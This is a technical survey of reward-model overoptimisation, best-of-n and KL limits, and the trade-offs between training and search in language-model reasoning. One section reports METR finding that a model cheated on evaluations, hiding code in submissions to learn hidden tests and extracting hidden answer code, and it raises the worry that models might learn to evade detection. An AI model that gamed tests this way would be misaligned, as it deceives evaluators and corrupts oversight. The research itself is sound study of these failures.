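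Iyengar's result appears to show the opposite pattern because it measures a different quantity. Iyengar measured $f$, the fraction of wrong solutions that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues compared the fraction of passing solutions that are wrong. The tests accepted 1.5% of wrong HumanEval solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Suppose a weak model has $p = 0.2$ and $f = 0.05$, while a strong one has $p = 0.9$ and $f = 0.31$. Accepted solutions are then right 83% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. Because $f$ can change with the policy, a developer who switches to a better one has to measure the checker's error rate again.

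### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and called its score the *gold* reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back 10% for testing, and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-$n$, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

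They measured optimisation by the KL divergence from the initial policy, which has a simple formula for best-of-$n$. Rank all possible responses by score and let $u$ be the fraction that score lower than a given response. If there are no ties, selecting the best of $n$ multiplies that response's probability by $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log(n u^{n-1})\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

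The divergence is 0.64 for $n = 4$, 3.6 for $n = 100$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. It is smaller when answers have tied scores. For example, best-of-4 with a perfect checker on the counting problem has a divergence of 0.48, because all correct answers get the same score.

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two curves fitted the gain in gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

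In both curves, the fitted number $\alpha$ sets the initial improvement and $\beta$ sets the later decline. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in earlier sections. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. If the gain peaked at 100 samples, it would not disappear until about 5 million. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

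Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. This makes it more credible than a curve fitted to all the data. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, so the gold reward declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

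PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. This doesn't show that best-of-$n$ is safer, because some changes to a policy increase its distance from the initial policy without affecting the proxy or gold reward. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

The experiments used a gold reward model in place of human judges, so its mistakes counted as correct. The prompts were general instructions, so the fitted numbers don't apply to maths problems with a final answer.

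### More samples, worse answers

A later paper, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), explains how much harm best-of-$n$ can do with a given reward model. It measures the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error $\epsilon^2$ on responses sampled from the reference policy. Best-of-$n$ can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the mean squared error on the responses it returns is at most $n\epsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. For $\epsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 0.10 with four samples and 0.50 with 100.

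Their full bound adds a term that shrinks as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The best $n$ balances the two terms. Huang and colleagues also prove that for some combinations of policy and reward model, the loss does grow roughly as $\sqrt{n\epsilon^2}$. In their GSM8K experiments, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ first rose and then fell as they added samples, while the reward model's score kept rising.

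Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-$n$. They measure how often its responses beat those of the reference policy in pairwise comparisons, and assume that the reward model usually ranks pairs correctly. Under these conditions, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is as good as any method that samples responses and scores them. It still fails when $n$ is too large. The right $n$ differs between prompts, and a developer can't find it without some measure of true quality.

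Search over partial solutions can also lose to plain sampling because a wrong early choice discards the better partial solutions. The experiments in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fit this explanation. Search guided by a process reward model did over 20% better than repeated sampling with a sample size of 1, but about 5% worse with a sample size of 32. Guided search improved more slowly than repeated sampling as the sample size grew, and this disadvantage was greater on harder problems.

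### How errors affect PPO

In PPO, an error in the reward changes what the policy learns. Suppose the answer key for the counting problem lists 280 instead of the correct 252, and every failed solution that opens with A ends in 280. Then 56% of the initial rollouts earn a reward, all for a wrong answer. PPO will train the policy to write 280 more often, and a better critic will only speed this up.

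An error in the critic doesn't change the goal, but it can distort the updates. If the critic overestimates the value after step A, the worse step, as 0.95, PPO with $\lambda = 0$ will at first reinforce A. With $\lambda = 1$, the error only adds noise, which may slow learning. Value flattening can also slow learning.

PPO also keeps training the critic on new outcomes. Only 20% of rollouts succeed after A, so these outcomes tend to lower the critic's prediction of 0.95. A search with a frozen value model doesn't get this correction and can repeat the same mistake on every attempt. PPO doesn't correct errors in the reward model, because it treats the reward model's score as the outcome.

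### Limiting the KL divergence

The usual protection is to keep the policy close to the reference policy, where the reward model is more reliable. In the example with one overrated response in a thousand, a policy can always answer correctly at a divergence of 0.89. Always writing an overrated response would require a divergence of 6.9, so a limit of about 1 would rule that out.

Gao and colleagues tested PPO with KL penalties of different sizes. Policies that had moved equally far from the initial model got the same gold reward, whatever the penalty, so a larger penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

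A developer still has to decide how far to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the limit to the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the limit on KL divergence and $q$ the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

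$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2qM)\}}.$$

Beyond a certain point, raising $K$ can't help because the data contains too little information about which responses are best. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of only about 2.3 in the KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the amount of data, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. They also used the gold scores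 to locate each peak. A developer without a gold model would need fresh human judgements or reliable answers to do this.

### Pessimistic scores and ensembles

Huang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster when a rare response becomes much more likely. If $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, the best policy under this penalty is

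$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty and the program chooses $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The weight of a response rises in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

In the example above, where correct responses score 0.9 and overrated ones score 0.99, the KL formula with $\beta = 0.01$ gives the overrated responses 95% of the probability, while the chi-squared formula with the same $\beta$ gives them about 1%. However, $\beta$ doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two formulas, and a small enough $\beta$ would make the chi-squared formula fail too.

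To apply the formula, the program draws samples to estimate $\lambda$, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. More samples bring the result closer to the intended policy, so the guaranteed minimum performance doesn't fall as $n$ grows. On GSM8K, accuracy held up as $n$ grew, while ordinary best-of-$n$ became less accurate. But Sriraman and Block point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-$n$ with a well-tuned $n$ mostly either did better than this method or needed fewer samples. Pessimism is mainly useful as protection when nobody knows the right $n$. Sriraman and Block prefer a different penalty, which also has a guarantee that doesn't weaken as $n$ grows.

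Another option is to score each response with several reward models and combine the scores, for example by taking the lowest, so that a bad response gets a high score only if every model overrates it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in Gao and colleagues' set-up and found that they reduce overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues also cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

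Ensembles help only to the extent that their members make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language-model judges on MATH-500, where a randomly chosen judge accepted a wrong answer about 51% of the time. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, compared with the roughly 15% expected if they had erred independently.

A majority vote over several judge calls makes the most common verdict more likely, whether or not it is right. On MATH-500, replacing one judge call with a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and the final success rate barely changed. On GPQA, the same vote reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by 4.8 points with 64 samples. Iyengar shows that extra calls lower the false-positive ceiling whenever they multiply the acceptance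 rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones.

### Retraining on new outputs

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses it was trained on. Developers can therefore pause, collect labels for the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gains add up to

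$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k\right).$$

Each doubling of the number of stages adds about $0.69\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d$, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from eight to 16. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it experimentally. The gains also can't continue forever, because the curve breaks down at very short distances. Retraining mainly corrects errors on unfamiliar responses. It wouldn't help if the people or programs that supply the new labels make the same mistakes as before.

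### Programs can be gamed too

A programmatic check avoids the errors of a learned reward model but can have flaws of its own. A formal proof checker comes closest to the ideal because it accepts only valid proofs, though Stroebl and colleagues note that most fields have nothing comparable. Unit tests cover only some inputs, and an answer checker ignores the reasoning. An agent that can run code may also be able to tamper with the test.

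METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

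The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Estimates from the same outputs differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on whether the checker recognises cheating.

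The evaluation alone doesn't show that outcome training caused the behaviour, because METR tested a finished model and didn't compare versions trained with different rewards. METR also says that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The cases do show that a passed test can be a false positive that more test inputs wouldn't prevent.

Adding a cheating detector to the reward might help, but it would give the policy another imperfect score to exploit. METR sees it as a good sign that OpenAI avoids training against the model's chain of thought, since such training could encourage a model to hide its intentions. It adds that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection.

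## Training, search, or both: what each adds

A developer who can check answers may spend computation on outcome training, on search, or on both. Training takes the same amount of computation however many questions the finished model answers, while search adds computation to every answer, so which uses less in total depends on the number of queries. The two may also differ in which problems they help a model solve, because it is disputed whether outcome training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it solve more often the ones it already could.

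### When training pays for itself

Suppose training and search would bring a model to the same accuracy. Training is then the cheaper choice once the number of queries exceeds

$$Q^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{value}}}{c_{\text{search}} - c_{\text{trained}}}.$$

The numerator contains two one-off costs, one for outcome training and the other for training the value model used in search. A majority vote needs no value model, so its $C_{\text{value}}$ is zero. The denominator is the extra cost of answering one query by search.

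For a realistic training cost, take ProRL v2, a reasoning model from Nvidia with 1.5 billion parameters. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, put its outcome training at 24,000 GPU-hours. Assume that one GPU-hour produces 2,000 responses, and that a majority vote over 16 responses from the untrained model would be just as accurate. (Both assumptions are invented for the example.) Each query then needs 15 extra responses, or 0.0075 GPU-hours, and

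$$Q^* = \frac{24{,}000}{0.0075} = 3.2 \text{ million queries}.$$

A popular chatbot might receive that many in a day. A researcher with 500 problems to solve would use less than four extra GPU-hours for search, so training a model for the purpose would make no sense. If training doubled the length of each response, the break-even point would rise to about 3.4 million.

Equal accuracy is the weakest assumption here, because some problems benefit from only one of the two methods. The formula also leaves out side effects. Wei and colleagues note that search can adapt to a single problem without risking damage to the policy's other abilities, whereas training changes the weights for every later query.

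### A small model with search or a larger model without

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared search with a different one-off expense, which was pretraining a larger model. They used the standard approximations that a model with $N$ parameters needs $6N$ operations per token in pretraining and $2N$ per token when it generates text. Making the model $M$ times larger multiplies both costs by $M$. With the same total budget, the small model can instead multiply its inference computation by

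$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{tokens generated over the model's lifetime}}{\text{tokens used in pretraining}}.$$

For a model 14 times larger, the three values of $R$ that they tested give very different allowances:

| $R$ | Inference computation available to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times the usual amount |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

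When a model will generate little text in total, nearly all the compute a larger model needs goes to pretraining. Training a smaller model instead leaves enough compute for a lot of search on each query. With heavy use, the saved compute is divided among many more queries, so each one gets less search.

Snell and colleagues tested this on MATH with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They divided the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best search settings for each level. In some comparisons, choosing settings this way matched best-of-$n$ with a quarter of the samples. Search with the small model generally beat the larger model on easy and medium problems, or when $R$ was low. On the hardest problems, search helped very little, and the larger model was usually the better use of compute.

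The comparison gives search an advantage by leaving the 2,048 attempts used to measure difficulty out of the compute count. The larger model might also have done better with more than a single greedy answer.

Later work confirmed that no single strategy is best for every model. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best strategy depends on the policy, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem. With a well-chosen strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, using more than 30 billion generated tokens. No strategy was best in every case, but the best achievable accuracy for a given type of model kept rising with inference compute.

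### Does outcome training add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before outcome training, which they call *base models*, with the same models after it. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. Their maths experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested programming and visual reasoning.

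The trained models were better with one response per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 responses per problem. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training went on, while pass@256 fell.

A two-problem example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves one problem 41% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%.

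| Responses per problem | 1 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, average pass@k | 21.5% | 47.8% | 51.2% | 93.4% |
| Trained model, average pass@k | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In Yue and colleagues' experiments, more problems had success rates near 100% after training, but more also had a success rate of zero.

The ideal solution to the penalised outcome objective raises the odds of a correct answer on every problem that the reference policy can solve at all, so pass@k should rise at every $k$. The loss of coverage must therefore come from how training works in practice. All problems share the same weights, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Rare successes also tend to be missing from the training data, because a small group of responses often contains none.

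Yue and colleagues tried several remedies. Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of eight raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's responses were as varied as the base model's helped only a little. Changing the training algorithm also made little difference. With each of the six algorithms tested, including PPO and GRPO, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

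By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model throughout the range of k, presumably because it had learned methods from a stronger model.

### What pass@k can and can't show

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, which becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing evidently doesn't explain most of the base models' successes, although the AIME sample is tiny. The crossover also appeared in the programming results, where a program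 is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by chance.

Failure is harder to interpret. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost certainly fail 1,024 times in a row. If training raised its success rate to 2%, pass@1,024 would go from nearly zero to nearly one, which would look like a new ability. The base model could already produce the solution in the sense that it gave it a positive probability, but it gives practically every text a positive probability. Calling an ability new therefore requires a threshold for the base model's success rate, and any value of $k$ sets a somewhat arbitrary one.

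Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already exist in the base model's distribution. Part of the evidence is that the trained model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as its own more likely responses. That test covered 16 responses from each model to just two problems, so it can't support a claim about all reasoning paths.

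Pass@k also assumes a perfect checker. A user who has one, and enough compute for hundreds of samples, might do better with a base model. Anyone who needs a single answer, or has to use an unreliable reward model to choose between answers, will usually be better off with the trained model.

### Longer training and the 2026 evidence

The best-known reply is *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which argues that prolonged training can produce strategies that the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling. On this view, earlier experiments stopped training too soon to find them.

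Long training runs can break down, however. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one in which scores on programming problems suddenly dropped, and others in which progress stalled while the KL divergence from the reference policy rose sharply. The remedy was to make the current policy the new reference policy, reset the optimiser's state and continue training.

The formula for the best policy suggests why resets matter. Each reset lets the next stage multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ again, so $m$ stages multiply them by $e^{m/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$, six stages would raise a success rate of one in a million to about 14%. A policy can't reach this optimum without sampling some correct answers along the way, but the calculation shows that training can go far beyond the base model's usual behaviour without producing anything the base model gave zero probability.

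Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, gives the most detailed test of such claims, comparing 20 trained models, including ProRL v2, with the models they started from, all of which already wrote long chains of thought. A response that hits the length limit scores zero, so Yang separates how often a model finishes from how often its finished responses are correct. For example, if a base model finishes 60% of its responses and 80% of those are correct, its accuracy is 48%. If the trained model finishes 90% and 82% of those are correct, its accuracy is 73.8%. Of this 25.8-point gain, 24.6 points come from finishing more often ($0.30 \times 0.82$) and only 1.2 from better answers ($0.60 \times 0.02$).

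A third component, *reach*, counts successes on problems where the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. To allow for luck, Yang subtracts the reverse case, where only the base model succeeds.

On physics problems, the base models for four of the trained models often hit the length limit used in training. Those four trained models gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. The other 16 gained 0.2 points from finishing and 3.2 from reliability. Net reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four physics and maths test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just five held up after more sampling and a reading of the solutions.

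ProRL v2 did not stand out by this measure, and its whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing more attempts. But reach excludes any problem on which the base model left any of its eight attempts unfinished. If those problems count as unsolved, ProRL v2's net reach rises to 6.7 points. The base models had also been trained on stronger models' solutions, which may have left less for outcome training to add.

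When outcome training begins may matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to a partly pretrained model and found that both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, outcome training mainly made existing successes more frequent. Yue and colleagues' pass@$k$ curves often crossed at values of $k$ above 32, so the rise in pass@32 doesn't rule out a crossover at larger $k$.

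Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test because the experimenter knows which skills a model has learned. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chain several calculations. When a model had been fine-tuned on chains of two, outcome training greatly improved its performance on chains of three to five. When fine-tuning had covered only the separate calculations, outcome training on the longer chains did not help. Other researchers have found that models can learn to combine skills through outcome training.

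*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests a way to reconcile these results. In experiments with three small models, mastering every individual skill wasn't enough for outcome training to work if the model never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills made complete solutions possible, and outcome training could then improve on them substantially. So outcome training can extend a skill to harder problems than the examples covered, if the policy sometimes succeeds. On ordinary maths benchmarks, the evidence still favours Yue and colleagues' view that most of the gain comes from solving familiar problems more reliably.

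### Imitating searches

Developers can also train a model on the record of a successful search, including its mistakes and corrections. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) argue that imitating such records uses data and computation less efficiently than methods with a verifier, such as outcome training and search guided by a reward model.

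The proof mainly assumes that the pretrained model's correct solutions to a problem vary a good deal, for example in length or style, and that its rewards vary enough for a reasonable share of samples to do noticeably better than average. A model trained by imitation then has to learn the whole mixture of solutions, including differences that don't affect the answer, while a method with a verifier only has to identify the better solutions and produce more of them. In the counting problem, for example, imitating correct solutions still left some that open with step A, whereas maximising the reward would favour always opening with step B. Under these assumptions, the advantage of verification grows as the models are allowed longer responses.

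Setlur and colleagues found the predicted advantage on an artificial task and on maths problems, with models of 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters. This is consistent with the success of distillation from R1, because their comparison holds the data and computation fixed, whereas distillation also benefits from everything that went into training the stronger model. The advantage should shrink when a model's correct solutions are nearly all alike, or when good solutions are so rare that a verifier is seldom given one to score.

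### Using search to produce training data

The TS-LLM and R1 papers both report trying a loop that trains the policy and the value model on search results, then searches again with both. With a perfect checker and perfect imitation, the gains compound. For example, if a policy solves a problem 1% of the time and learns in each round to match the success rate of best-of-4, its success rate rises to about 4% after one round and 15% after two.

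| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with one response | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |

Four rounds give the same success rate as best-of-256, since $4^4 = 256$, but the final policy needs to generate only one response. Checker errors would also compound, and the success rate would stay at zero on problems the policy never solves.

Formal mathematics comes closest to these conditions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, writes proofs in the Lean language, and a program checks every step. DeepMind trained it with AlphaZero-style reinforcement learning on millions of problems that a model had translated into Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition.

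For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof also spent days generating millions of variants of each problem and training on them before it found a proof. The compute for this training belongs with search in the break-even formula, because it serves a single problem and isn't spread over later queries.

Wu and colleagues' DeepSearch adds tree search to outcome training for ordinary written solutions. It starts from ProRL v2 and selects training problems that the model solves less than a quarter of the time. For each problem, it grows a tree of solution steps and checks the finished answers. If none is correct, it trains on the wrong solution that the policy wrote with the least uncertainty, on the theory that confident mistakes are the most useful to correct. It stores correct solutions for later rounds to avoid repeating the search.

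The program then passes a score back to each step of the solution, positive if the final answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. The full score is +1 or −1, and later steps get more of it. For example, the fifth of ten steps gets half. The training algorithm uses these scores to determine which steps to reinforce, but they aren't estimates of the chance of success, and DeepSearch has no learned value model. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

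| Further training after ProRL v2 | GPU-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| 325 ordinary steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| 1,875 ordinary steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| 50 steps with tree search | 330 | 62.95% |

DeepSearch's tree search improved accuracy more than ordinary training did, with less than a fifth of the computation, at a point where ordinary training had almost stopped helping. The improvement was only 1.25 points, and the simplest version of the method reduced accuracy to 60.27%. Accuracy improved only after changes to how the program assigned credit and chose which branch to extend. Wu and colleagues also claim a 72-fold gain in efficiency over ProRL v2's training, based on 330 GPU-hours against 24,000, but DeepSearch needs the model that those 24,000 hours produced.

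### Search within one chain of thought

A reasoning model can do its own search within a single response by trying an approach, checking the result and going back if something looks wrong. An outcome reward encourages this search whenever it leads to more correct answers, without anyone having to label the individual steps.

Yue and colleagues found long, self-correcting solutions to hard AIME problems among the base model's samples, so outcome training doesn't have to create this behaviour. More backtracking isn't always better. When Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems, words such as "wait" and "actually" became half as common, but the model was just as reliable on the problems it finished both before and after training, which suggests that much of the earlier backtracking was unnecessary.

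How well this internal search works depends on how well the model can recognise its own mistakes. Suppose each attempt at the counting problem is correct 41% of the time, and the model always keeps a correct answer but notices only 80% of wrong ones. If it starts afresh whenever it notices a mistake, its success rate approaches

$$\frac{0.41}{0.41 + 0.2 \times 0.59} \approx 78\%.$$

False positives set the same limit here, where the model checks its own work. Longer chains of reasoning can't raise that limit, but training that improves the model's checking can.

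The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but in a chain each new attempt can build on earlier ones or repeat their mistakes. Snell and colleagues compared independent attempts with successive revisions, using a model they had trained to revise its answers. On easy problems, using the whole budget for successive revisions worked best. Harder problems often needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts, probably because it is better to replace a solution that takes the wrong approach than to polish it.

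External search can still help a model that already searches within its chain of thought, as majority voting did for R1 and tree search did for an outcome-trained Qwen3-4B. Both methods need the separate attempts to differ in useful ways, so they gain less when training makes a policy's responses more alike. If every chain adds the three counts without subtracting the overlaps and gets 280, sampling another thousand chains won't correct the error, but a short program that checks every number from 100 to 999 will return the correct answer, 252.
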